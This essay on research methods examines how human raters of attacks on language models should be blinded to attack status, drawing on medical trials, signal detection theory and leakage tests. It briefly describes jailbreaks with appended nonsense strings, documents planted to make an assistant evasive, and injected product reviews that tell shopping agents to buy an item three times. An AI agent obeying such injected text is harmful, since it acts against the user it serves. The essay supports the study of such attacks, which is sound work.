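Raters may receive training as well as a warning, and the evidence on training is contradictory. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed 13 experimental and control conditions from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players how misinformation works. Compared with the control conditions, the games did not significantly improve players' ability to distinguish true from false news, but they made players more inclined to call any item false. The estimate for ability was imprecise, so the data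 are also consistent with a modest improvement.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached the opposite conclusion from 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved ability without making people more sceptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. However, the meta-analysis that found a benefit from financial incentives, with 30,530 participants, also found, like Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, that media literacy lessons and similar interventions led to a stricter criterion and no gain in ability.

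The studies with larger samples have therefore not settled whether training changes ability, the criterion or both. A typical warning to raters is also much more limited than these interventions. *Bad News* takes about 15 minutes to play and lets people practise six manipulation techniques, whereas a sentence saying that some answers are adversarial does not teach raters how to recognise an evasion. Such a sentence is more like the warning that Clayton and colleagues tested, and it could shift the criterion even if Simchon and colleagues are right about training.

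## Evidence from comparisons of blinded and unblinded rating

Signal detection theory explains how knowing the attack status could change a rating, but not how often this happens or how large the change is. Most measurements come from medicine. In the best studies, a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain differences in the results.

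### The same cases rated both ways

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 randomised trials of this kind, with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed, and most depended a good deal on the assessor's opinion. The review excluded trials in which the blinded and unblinded assessors could see each other's results.

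The review summarises each trial with a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose blinded assessors find unhealed wounds in 30 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 untreated ones. The odds of an unhealed wound are 30 to 70, or 0.43, with the treatment and 50 to 50, or 1, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.43, and a value below 1 means that the treatment appears to help. Now suppose unblinded assessors examine the same patients and find 27 unhealed wounds in the treated group and 50 in the untreated group. Their odds ratio is 27/73, or 0.37, and so

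ratio of odds ratios = unblinded odds ratio ÷ blinded odds ratio = 0.37 ÷ 0.43 = 0.86

A ratio of 1 means that the unblinded and blinded assessors estimated the same treatment effect, and a ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessors' estimate was more favorable to the treatment.

The ratio averaged 0.64 across the 21 trials, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.43 to 0.96. In the wound example, a ratio of 0.64 would mean that the unblinded assessors found 21 or 22 unhealed wounds in the treated group instead of 30.

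Results in single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. One trial with an extreme result in the unexpected direction compared a new oral version of a drug for an eye infection with the intravenous version. The unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous version, perhaps because they trusted it more. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct the results of other trials, because neither the size nor the direction of the bias can be predicted for a particular trial.

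The unblinded assessors were more generous to both groups of patients, recording 18% fewer treatment failures than the blinded assessors in the control groups (563 against 686) and 35% fewer in the treated groups (421 against 649). The rater's criterion moved in opposite directions for the two groups in the previous section's worked example, but unequal shifts in the same direction also create a bias.

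Unblinded raters can also bias a result by changing very few labels. In the 12 trials with the relevant data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Across all 21 trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In a trial of a multiple sclerosis treatment, reclassifying 2 of the 140 patients would have been enough. The estimated effect depends on the difference between two counts, which is usually much smaller than the number of patients, so a few errors in the same direction can change it considerably. A study of the Ellerby archive could be just as sensitive to how its raters treated a few borderline answers.

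Each of the 21 trials had at least one flaw as an experiment on blinding, although these flaws did not clearly affect the results. In some, the two assessments took place at different times, or a nurse made one and a doctor made the other, or one assessor saw the wound and the other saw a photograph. The 12 trials with data on agreement gave a milder average of 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94).

The review also tested whether the bias depended on how subjective the outcome was or how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial. The average was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. More bias is expected when outcomes are more subjective, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The bias had no clear link to the assessor's involvement. With 21 trials, these tests could have missed a real relationship. The only trial whose unblinded assessors reached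 their verdicts by consensus showed no bias (1.06, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.43). This is only slight evidence that discussion helps, because the trial may have differed from the others in other ways.

A later, larger analysis found a smaller effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined this review with two other reviews of within-trial comparisons. One covered outcomes measured as the time until an event, and the other compared local investigators with blinded central reviewers in cancer trials. Across the 83 trials in the three reviews, the ratio was 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92).

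The review of time-to-event outcomes had found a comparable ratio of 0.73, so the cancer trials probably account for most of the move towards 1. Those trials also test blinding less directly, because a central reviewer differs from a local investigator in more than what they know. Treating 0.64 and 0.86 as results for different mixtures of trials is therefore safer than assuming that the newer figure is a correction of the older one.

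Pitre and colleagues also report a within-trial study of scores on continuous scales, which are closer to the 0-to-5 ratings that some jailbreak studies use. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by about 0.2 standard deviations.

*Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* (Dukkipati, Chihi and colleagues, 2017) compares blinded and unblinded measurements by the same experimenter. The experimenter measured the size of a certain type of nerve-cell connection in healthy mice and in mice with a version of ALS, a fatal disease of the motor neurons. When blinded to which mice were diseased, the experimenter found no significant difference. The experimenter then measured the same slices of tissue, among others, while knowing which mice they came from, and the connections appeared about 20% smaller in the diseased mice. The experimenter did not know that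 the comparison was about blinding.

Expectations can influence even the measurement of an area, because someone has to choose which connections to measure and draw a line around each one. This is so even though measuring an area seems more objective than judging whether an answer is evasive. But the result comes from one person, and the unblinded measurements included extra slices. Sampling alone could matter a great deal. In mice of another age, measuring more connections per cell gave an 8% decrease in size, while measuring fewer gave a 16% increase. The experiment shows that a false difference can appear without blinding, but it is too small to show how often this happens.

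### Comparisons between different studies

Most research on blinding compares trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. This makes far more data available, but the two groups of trials differ in other ways. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials in which at least some of the people involved knew the treatment and the outcome needed an assessor. Assessment was blinded in 15 of the 21 trials with independent assessors, but in only 6 of the 25 where a doctor or carer assessed the outcome. Comparing blinded with unblinded trials therefore partly compares independent assessors with doctors and carers.

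Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 studies of this type, covering 1,579 trials, and found a ratio of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). They also report a ratio of 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) after adjustment for other features of the trials, but that figure rests on a single study with 397 trials. The number of trials matches a study whose ratio was already 1.01 before any adjustment, so the change from 0.82 to 1.04 probably reflects the different set of trials rather than the adjustment.

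Evidence from outside medicine points towards an effect of blinding, though not consistently. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, matched blind experiments in evolutionary biology with similar experiments that were not blind, and extracted the results without knowing which experiments were blind. The effect was larger in the experiment without blinding in 53 of the 83 pairs, and effects in experiments without blinding were about 27% larger on average. The percentage compares standardised differences between groups, so it is not directly comparable with a ratio of odds ratios.

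The blind experiments also tended to have larger samples, averaging about 66 compared with 39 for the nonblind ones. Small studies often report larger effects, because a small study with an unremarkable result is less likely to be published. The difference in sample size could therefore explain part of the 27%.

Holman and colleagues also used software to classify thousands of papers as blind or not blind. Papers without blinding contained a higher proportion of statistically significant results, but the researchers found no clear difference among p-values reported as exact numbers. They note that none of this evidence is experimental, so it can't establish that the lack of blinding caused the larger effects.

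### Evidence that blinding made no difference

The main evidence against an effect comes from *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), which Pitre and colleagues seem to have used for their adjusted figure. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of similar treatments. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who led the 2012 review, was also the senior author of this study, so the conflicting findings come from overlapping research teams.

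For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), based on 397 trials, about half of which had blinded assessors. The bias also did not grow with subjectivity. The ratios were 0.94 for outcomes that required little judgement, 1.05 for a moderate amount and 1.10 for the most. The intervals around these figures are wide, but if anything the trend is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

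This study deserves considerable weight. The researchers specified the main analyses in advance, separated the blinding of assessors from that of patients and doctors, and contacted some trial teams whose reports were unclear. Other flaws in the trials probably do not explain the lack of a difference. Unblinded trials tend to have more of the other flaws that exaggerate effects, which should have made blinding look more important than it is. Adjusting for several of those flaws changed the results little.

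Other explanations are harder to exclude. As Pitre and colleagues point out, researchers may be more likely to blind assessors when they expect serious bias. The unblinded trials would then be mainly those where blinding mattered least. Trial reports can also misstate who was blinded, and misclassifying trials makes the groups look more alike. Moustgaard and colleagues conclude that blinding may matter less than people believe or that their method may have missed its effect. They recommend repeating the study and continuing to blind in the meantime.

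*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* provides similar evidence on harmful side effects. It compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) for unblinded assessors, and 1.01 for subjective outcomes alone. The same research found clear differences when patients or healthcare providers were unblinded, so its method could detect an effect. However, assessors may have weaker hopes about side effects than about whether a treatment works, which would leave less bias to find.

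These findings may differ because blinding matters only for subjective outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) seems to support this explanation. It reports a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) from four studies that analysed objective and subjective outcomes together, but 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. However, the 0.64 is the result from Hróbjartsson and colleagues again, and it comes from comparisons within trials, while the 1.01 comes from comparisons between trials. The difference between the two ratios could therefore be due to the type of outcome, the type of comparison or both.

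Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) are more confident that there is an effect. Their newer survey of 41 studies, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, reports a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes. They rate the certainty of this finding as high, whereas Pitre and colleagues had rated the certainty of their own within-trial result as moderate and that of most of their other results as low.

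| Source | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Same patients, mostly subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Same patients, three reviews combined | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials, unadjusted | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Wang and colleagues | Survey of 41 studies, subjective outcomes | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
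| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials, subjective outcomes | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Page and colleagues | Different trials, all outcomes | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
| *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* | Different trials, side effects | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

The results conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures. A ratio of 0.91 would fall within every interval in the table except the one for side effects, though it is not necessarily the right answer, because the rows share some trials and cover different outcomes. A bias that is modest on average, but much larger in some trials and absent or reversed in others, would fit most of this evidence. Comparisons within trials deserve more weight than those between trials because they hold the patients constant.

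### Giving observers false information

Some of the disagreement between blinded medical assessors and those who know the treatment could arise because that knowledge makes ratings more accurate. Experiments that give observers false information avoid this problem, because relying on it can only make ratings less accurate.

Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) showed veterinary students the same recordings of animals twice, altering one copy slightly so that the students would not recognise it. The students received correct information about the animals for one viewing and false information for the other. They scored cattle as panting more heavily when they believed the air was 5°C warmer than it was. They saw a higher ratio of friendly to hostile contact between pigs supposedly bred for good social behaviour. They also judged hens supposedly from an organic farm to have more positive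 emotions and fewer negative ones.

The size of each student's bias in rating the hens was related to what the student already thought about welfare on organic and conventional farms. If raters of model outputs behave the same way, the effect of the word "attacked" will vary between raters. It could be large for someone who believes that planted documents nearly always work and very small for someone with no opinion.

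In *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* (2024), researchers led half the students to expect hungry pigeons and the other half to expect well-fed ones, then showed them a video of a flock. Students who expected hungry birds counted considerably more pecks, but expectations had no detectable effect on estimates of how many birds were feeding. The researchers had thought the peck count would be the more objective of the two measures.

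The students did not always believe what the researchers had led them to expect, and their bias followed what they actually expected, not the group they were in. This weakens the experiment as evidence of cause and effect, because only the group was randomly assigned. Students who noticed a lot of pecking may have decided for themselves that the birds were hungry. Similarly, in any experiment on attack status, telling raters that an item was attacked doesn't guarantee that they will expect the attack to have worked.

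### From patients to model outputs

Deciding whether the depot answer is evasive is a yes-or-no judgement with many borderline cases, like the outcomes that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied. Text is also easier to study than patients, because it stays the same whoever reads it. A doctor who knows the treatment may question a patient differently, and a patient who knows it may describe the same symptoms differently. Some of the bias in medical trials may come from these interactions, in which case the medical figures would be too high for ratings of text.

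Motives could also differ. Doctors usually hope that a treatment works, while a rater hired for an afternoon may not care whether an attack does. Authors who rate their own attack are more like the doctors. The medical evidence doesn't show how much this matters, because the test for a link with the assessor's involvement was weak.

With those reservations, the medical ratios roughly indicate how large the bias could be. Researchers testing an attack hope to find more evasive answers among the attacked items, so exaggeration would raise the odds ratio instead of lowering it, and a medical ratio of 0.64 corresponds to 1/0.64, or 1.56. In the earlier example of an attack that did nothing, blinded raters called about 23% of answers evasive in both groups. With a bias of 1.56, split evenly between the groups, raters would call about 27% of attacked answers and 19% of clean ones evasive, a false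 gap of 8 percentage points. A medical ratio of 0.86 would produce a gap of just under 3 points.

The criteria chosen in the earlier example produced a 24-point gap, a much stronger bias than the medical averages. But those averages include neutral assessors as well as committed ones, so the bias could be larger than average in a study whose raters all expected the attack to work. Even a 3-point gap could change which of two similar defences appears better.

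Evidence from experiments in which people rate text would be more relevant here. A source-label experiment shows people identical text with different claims about its origin, for example that a person or an AI system wrote it. Swapping the labels separates their effect from that of the writing. These labels differ from the headline tags described earlier, which told readers the answer. However, "AI-written" may affect how much a reader likes a text, while "attacked" suggests a particular kind of failure, so we couldn't infer the size of one label's effect from the other's.

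Seeing an automated judge's verdict first could have a stronger effect than either label, because it supplies a ready-made answer. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. Researchers could measure this effect by showing some raters a correct verdict, some a deliberately wrong one and some none. If raters who saw the wrong verdict made more errors than those who saw none, the difference would measure the verdict's influence. The wrong verdicts are needed because a rater who follows a correct verdict gives the same answer as one who reached it independently.

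### An experiment on attack status

None of the comparisons above varied what raters knew about an attack. Researchers could do this with a pool of answers from the Ellerby assistant that included clean answers and answers from both successful and failed attacks. For each rater, a computer would randomly label each answer "attacked" or "clean", regardless of its true status. Each rater would see an answer only once, and every answer would appear under both labels to different raters. If raters called the same answers evasive more often under the label "attacked", the label must have caused the difference.

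A third group of raters, who saw no label, would show whether "attacked" makes people more willing to call an answer evasive, "clean" makes them less willing, or both. Putting people who wrote the attacks and outside raters in separate groups would directly test the role of motive. The researchers would have to tell all the raters afterwards that some labels were false.

In a version without deception, researchers would tell some raters the true attack status and others nothing, then compare the two groups on the gap between their ratings of attacked and clean answers. This design is closer to real studies. Comparing the ratings with reference labels from experts who did not know the status could also show whether knowing it makes raters more accurate, which is a premise of the objection in the previous section.

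The version with random labels would need about 450 ratings under each label, or 900 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a false gap of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level. The truthful version would need about four times as many. For a gap of just under 3 points, even the version with random labels would need nearly 4,000 ratings under each label. These rough figures treat every rating as independent, but they show why a team can't settle the question by having a colleague re-rate a validation sample of 150 answers with the status visible.

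## Whether raters can guess the attack status anyway

Raters who have not been told the attack status may still work it out from clues in the items, their order, the instructions or the interface. Such clues are called leakage. Clinical trials have the same problem. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* mentions a trial of zinc for the common cold in which the blinding failed because zinc has a distinctive taste and aftertaste. The EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, which explains one of the blinding entries in the current CONSORT checklist, warns that slight differences between treatments can cause serious bias. It also notes that only 8% of 300 reports of blinded trials discussed the risk of unblinding.

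### Where the clues come from

Odd wording is the most obvious clue. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) studies jailbreaks that add a string of unrelated words and symbols to a harmful request. In one example, the model's response lists "Edinburgh" among security measures, apparently because the word was in the added string. A rater who saw only the response would not know where the word came from, but might well suspect that something had interfered with the model.

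Other clues appear only when a rater has seen many items. Suppose every document planted in the Ellerby archive claims that the records contradict one another. A single answer saying that "accounts differ" is weak evidence of an attack, since an archive with few records could lead to the same phrase. But a rater who reads it in twenty answers, about trams, a flood and a mayor's resignation, may start to see a pattern. Researchers who check the items for leakage one at a time will miss this clue.

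File names can also reveal the attack status, as can item numbers if all the attacked runs are numbered above 500. Even with neutral names, if the screen labels every attacked answer "System A" and every clean one "System B", a rater who identifies one attacked answer knows the status of all the others. The EQUATOR Network warns of the same risk in trials that use one code for each treatment group instead of one for each patient. The order of the items is a similar clue if attacked and clean answers alternate, or if the attacked ones all come last.

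The rubric can also hint at the attack status. A category called "confused by contradictory sources" describes what the attack does, so a rater who uses it is also guessing at the cause. "Does not give a year" could describe the same answer without suggesting why the assistant hedged. But if a rubric has four categories for kinds of evasion and one for everything else, raters will guess that the study is about evasion, whatever the categories are called.

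### How well people recognise altered text

Some of the best measurements of whether raters can spot an attack come from an older type, which swaps a few words in a text so that a classifier mislabels it. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine such attacks on short film and service reviews. Each of 378 participants read five altered reviews shuffled with five original ones, and said whether each was written by a human or altered by a computer. Participants judged 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered.

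These two figures give d′, the measure of how well people can tell two groups apart:

d′ = z(0.6033) − z(0.2143) = 0.26 − (−0.79) = 1.05

Here z converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With a d′ of 1.05, a person judging an even mix of altered and original texts could be right about 70% of the time, versus 50% by guessing. Not telling raters the status of texts like these would therefore hide much of that information, but far from all of it.

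How much bias this lets through depends on what raters do with their suspicions. In the earlier example of an attack that did nothing, raters who knew the status reported a false gap of 24 percentage points between attacked and clean answers. Suppose that blinded raters guess the status as well as these participants did and then treat each guess as a fact. They would apply their "attacked" standard to 60% of the attacked answers and 21% of the clean ones, so

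false gap = (0.6033 − 0.2143) × 24 points ≈ 9 points

Blinding would still remove more than half of the bias. The remaining gap would probably be smaller in practice, since raters who are unsure of a guess are likely to act on it less. The calculation also assumes that the guesses don't depend on how evasive each answer seems.

Unclear meaning was a strong clue that a review had been altered. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews that they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors did not make a text more suspicious, but they may have read the answers backwards. The question was whether each text respected the rules of grammar. If "yes" meant that it did, then, as one would expect, participants suspected more of the altered reviews that seemed ungrammatical (73.0%) than of those that seemed grammatical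 (44.6%).

These participants were looking for alterations because the questionnaire asked about them. Raters who are concentrating on whether an answer gives a year may notice less. But they may read several hundred items, which gives them more chance to learn what attacked items look like.

An earlier test had a similar result. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*) showed people a shuffled mix of original film-review sentences and sentences that a program had altered by swapping in synonyms. People correctly classified 69.2% as original or altered, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 if the mix was even and they favoured neither answer.

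The researchers then made the program use closer synonyms and avoid grammatical errors. Raters' accuracy fell to 58.8%, or a d′ of about 0.4, but the attack's success rate on these reviews also fell, from 86.6% to 10.6%. A team could therefore blind its raters better by including only attacks that are hard to spot, but it would then be measuring a different and possibly much weaker attack.

Neither study covers documents that a language model writes from scratch. Their figures are a poor guide to how often people would notice these, because a fluent document need not contain any awkward substitutions. Raters may still recognise a language model's style, but this reveals the attack status only if the clean documents have a different style. A polished modern summary would stand out among Ellerby's council minutes from the 1950s. It would be much less noticeable if the researchers had the same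 model write a harmless summary for each clean run. The planted document's style matters less when raters see only the assistant's answers, because the same assistant writes them in both conditions.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, describe a medical trial that offers a loose comparison. Cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation came from an AI system or from a sonographer, a specialist who performs ultrasound scans. For the AI's interpretations, they guessed correctly 557 times, guessed wrongly 427 times and answered "don't know" 756 times. Even experts may find it hard to identify the source when people and machines do the same task. But nobody designed these interpretations to mislead a reader or a model, so they may lack the clues that a planted document contains. A direct test would repeat the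 experiment of Dyrmishi and colleagues with planted and harmless documents written by the same language model.

### Testing the blind

Researchers can check whether raters are able to tell the attack status by asking them to guess it for each item and say how sure they are. *Drug-Free Noninvasive Thermal Nerve Block*, a study of sham medical devices, combined both questions in five options, from "strongly believe" that the treatment was a sham to "strongly believe" that it was real, with "do not know" in the middle. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* also asked patients why they made their guess. Reasons would be especially useful in an attack study, because researchers could learn from an answer such as "another one about contradictory records" what gave the status away.

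Bang's blinding index, which dates from 2004, summarises the guesses for each group separately:

index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all responses, including "don't know"

An index of 1 means every guess was correct, 0 means correct and wrong guesses were equal in number, and −1 means every guess was wrong. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* reports guesses from 139 women who had a procedure on the lining of the womb and 139 who had a placebo. In the procedure group, 89 guessed correctly, 18 guessed wrongly and 32 did not know, for an index of (89 − 18) ÷ 139, or 0.51. In the placebo group, 72 guessed correctly and 40 guessed wrongly, for an index of 0.23.

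The table shows invented results for 300 answers from the Ellerby assistant.

| Answers | Guessed "attacked" | Guessed "clean" | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 attacked | 75 | 30 | 45 | 0.30 |
| 150 clean | 45 | 60 | 45 | 0.10 |

If the guesses are independent, the 95% intervals are about 0.17 to 0.43 for the attacked answers and −0.03 to 0.23 for the clean ones, so some leakage seems likely. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list 0.2 and 0.3 as common cut-offs for acceptable blinding, but they call these ad hoc and prefer that researchers report the estimates with their intervals.

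The index for one group can be misleading on its own. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had the sham version also thought it was real, so their index was −0.81. Most patients believed they had received the real treatment, whichever one they had. A suspicious rater who calls every answer "attacked" would also score 1 on the attacked answers and −1 on the clean ones, without being able to tell them apart.

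Adding the two indices corrects for this, because the suspicious rater's total is 0. The total also gives a rough estimate of how much bias could remain. When nobody answers "don't know", half the total equals the difference used earlier to calculate the false gap. Half the total is 0.39 for Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose indices are 0.21 for altered texts and 0.57 for originals. For the Ellerby answers, half the total is 0.20, so roughly a fifth of the 24-point gap, or 5 points, might remain if raters acted on their guesses.

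A rater who answers "don't know" may have no idea or may just be reluctant to commit to a guess. In a 1994 statin trial, also discussed by Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, the researchers asked patients who had given this answer to guess anyway. Of those who did, 124 were right and 122 were wrong, so most of them probably had no idea.

Researchers should also calculate the index for each rater. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, the overall indices were 0.09 for treated participants and −0.10 for controls. One assessor answered "I do not know" every time, while another had indices of 0.27 and −0.23, which suggests that this assessor tended to guess that participants had received the treatment. In an attack study, an overall index near zero could similarly hide one rater who had worked out how to tell the attack status.

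### Correct guesses without leakage

A rater can also guess the status correctly because the attack worked. Suppose that 70 of 100 attacked answers and 20 of 100 clean ones are evasive, and that a rater guesses "attacked" for every evasive answer and "clean" for the rest. The index is (70 − 30) ÷ 100, or 0.40, for the attacked answers and (80 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.60, for the clean ones. The blinding appears to have failed badly, even though the rater used only the outcome they were supposed to judge.

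Guess tests are controversial in medicine mainly because patients and doctors often know whether the patient has improved, so a correct guess may show only that they were right about the treatment's effectiveness, according to the EQUATOR Network. The 2001 version of CONSORT asked researchers how they had assessed the success of blinding. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) explains that the next version dropped this request because there was little evidence to support the practice and theoretical concerns about its validity. The 2025 version does not ask for a test either, though researchers who run one are encouraged to report it fully, along with its limitations.

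Guesses based only on the outcome are less harmful than guesses based on leakage. If a rater suspects an attack only because an answer is evasive, identical answers will raise the same suspicion and should get the same label, whether or not they came from an attack. A leak, such as a file name or a telltale phrase, could lead the rater to treat two equally evasive answers differently, which is the bias that blinding is meant to prevent.

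Attack researchers can separate these two explanations more easily than doctors can, because they can compare answers with the same outcome. In the example, the rater guesses "attacked" for all 90 evasive answers. The index is 1 for the 70 attacked answers and −1 for the 20 clean ones, so the total is 0 and the apparent leakage disappears. If raters could still tell attacked evasions from clean ones, they would have to be using another clue. Failed attacks also help, because a rater who can tell them from good clean answers can't be relying on the attack's success.

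The labels used to sort answers by outcome should come from people other than the raters who are guessing attack status. A rater's own labels may already reflect their suspicions, so sorting by them could hide the leakage the test is meant to detect. Even with independent labels, some evasive answers are more evasive than others, so a small remaining difference might still come from the outcome.

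### What the pool has to contain

Rajput and Subramanyam gave raters only attacked items, so there was no attack status to hide. An automated judge had given both their jailbreak method and its closest rival a 100% success rate against one model, so they had human raters compare the quality of the responses. For each of 20 harmful requests, they chose one response from each method that the judge had marked as a success. Four researchers then rated all 40 responses from 1 to 5 for relevance, harmfulness and fluency. Their method scored higher on all three, with the largest difference in relevance (4.62 against 3.62).

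That pool can be used to compare how bad the two methods' successes are. It can't show how often the raters would have given similar scores to clean responses, or whether the judge missed any successful attacks. The researchers could still have hidden which method produced each response. The paper says the raters worked independently, but not whether they knew the method. Hiding it might have been only partly effective, because the average fluency score was 4.26 for the new method and 3.65 for its rival. Raters who saw both methods' responses to the same request could have learned to tell them apart by fluency.

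Blinding requires clean items as well as attacked ones, but the mix of outcomes also matters. If every attacked answer is evasive and every clean one is good, raters can infer the status from the outcome, and you can't tell from their guesses whether the status leaked in some other way or the attacks just succeeded. The pool therefore needs failed attacks and clean answers that are evasive for ordinary reasons. A random sample will often include both.

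An even split between attacked and clean items is a sensible default. It prevents raters from doing well by always guessing the more common status, and Bang's index works best with groups of equal size. Researchers can calculate rates for attacked and clean items separately, so the split doesn't need to match real-world proportions.

### Rare and common outcomes

The mix of items can also change how raters label the outcome, even if they cannot guess which items are attacked. This effect depends on how common evasive answers are in the pool, whether or not attacks caused them.

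People searching images for a target tend to miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the terms used earlier, people mainly adopt a stricter criterion.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found a shift in the opposite direction. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to see innocuous ones as unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it.

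Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the two results. They found that people's criterion became stricter when they learned after each judgement whether they were right, and looser when they did not, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). One possible reason is that people who are repeatedly told that "no" was correct come to expect it. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers may make them doubt their idea of what they are looking for.

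Raters of AI answers seldom get feedback on each label, so a looser criterion seems the greater risk for them. If only 5% of the answers are evasive, a rater may start to count the answer that narrowed the depot's closure to 1958 or 1959 as evasive. But the effect may be weak. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found only small changes in what people counted as mental illness. Caruso and colleagues note that in practical search tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the bias against rare targets but did not reliably create the opposite bias.

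In a shuffled pool, any shift of this kind should affect attacked and clean answers alike. Separate batches are riskier, because evasive answers would be rare in one and common in the other. Raters could apply a looser criterion to the clean batch and make a working attack look weaker than it is. A break between batches may not solve this. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin lesion images, reports that how common disease was in earlier images had lasting effects. For the same reason, attack success rates from pools with very different mixes are hard to compare, even if the rubric is the same.

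### Preparing a rating pool

A colleague who will not rate the answers can prepare the pool as follows:

1. **Draw attacked and clean items.** Take equal numbers at random from the logs, without looking at the answers or the automated judge's verdicts. Keep the failed attacks.

2. **Match topic and length.** Choose questions on the same topics for both groups, and give the clean runs harmless documents that match the planted ones. Don't select answers by length. If the attack makes answers longer, picking unusually long clean answers to match them would distort the comparison.

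3. **Strip identifiers.** Give every item its own random code, and remove file names, dates, run numbers and model names. Check that the rubric describes what an answer does without naming a cause. Leave the wording of the answers alone, because editing it could remove the very thing that the raters have to judge.

4. **Shuffle.** Use a different random order for each rater, so that the same items don't always come last. Any practice items should contain a similar mix of outcomes to the main pool.

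5. **Keep paired versions apart.** A rater who sees the attacked and clean answers to the same question can compare them and guess which is which. Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided this by never showing participants an altered review together with its original in the main part of their test. If the study needs labels for both versions, half the raters can see the attacked answer to a given question and the other half the clean one, with the halves swapped for the next question. This takes twice as many raters for the same number of labels per answer.

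6. **Run a pilot guess test.** Use people who will not take part in the main rating, since the test draws their attention to the attack. Decide beforehand what result would lead to changes in the pool. With 100 responses per group and 30% of them "don't know", each index has a margin of error of about 0.16, so a small pilot will find only large leaks. Compare answers with the same outcome before concluding that there is a leak.

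7. **Lock the labels before unblinding.** Save each rater's final labels in a file that nobody can edit, and only then ask the main raters to guess the status of a sample of items. Open the key after they have submitted their guesses. If a rater later wants to change a label, record the change separately and keep the blinded label for the main analysis.

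## What raters have to be told

Raters cannot label some items from the text alone, so they need background information. Researchers also have duties to raters who may read harmful or false material. Either reason for telling raters more can conflict with hiding the attack status.

### Judging an attack without knowing its goal

The agents tested in *Who Pays the Price?* shopped in a simulated online store whose product reviews could contain injected instructions. One malicious review claimed that the store was dropping single-unit orders and that agents therefore had to buy the item three times. This attack succeeded only if the agent completed three separate orders, so two orders or one order for three units did not count. Another review promoted a particular alternative product, and buying any other alternative counted as a failed attack. A rater who saw only the purchases might notice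 something odd but would need to be told these rules to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

The researchers therefore gave the raters everything the automated judge received, including the shopper's task, the injected text, the attacker's goal, the success condition and the full record of the run. Raters labelled each run independently, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The consensus matched the judge's label on 90.66% of runs for attack success, 89.74% for whether the attack disrupted the shopper's own task, and 87.88% for erratic behaviour such as looping. The raters did not know which agent or model had produced a run, but there was no attack status to hide from them because every run was attacked.

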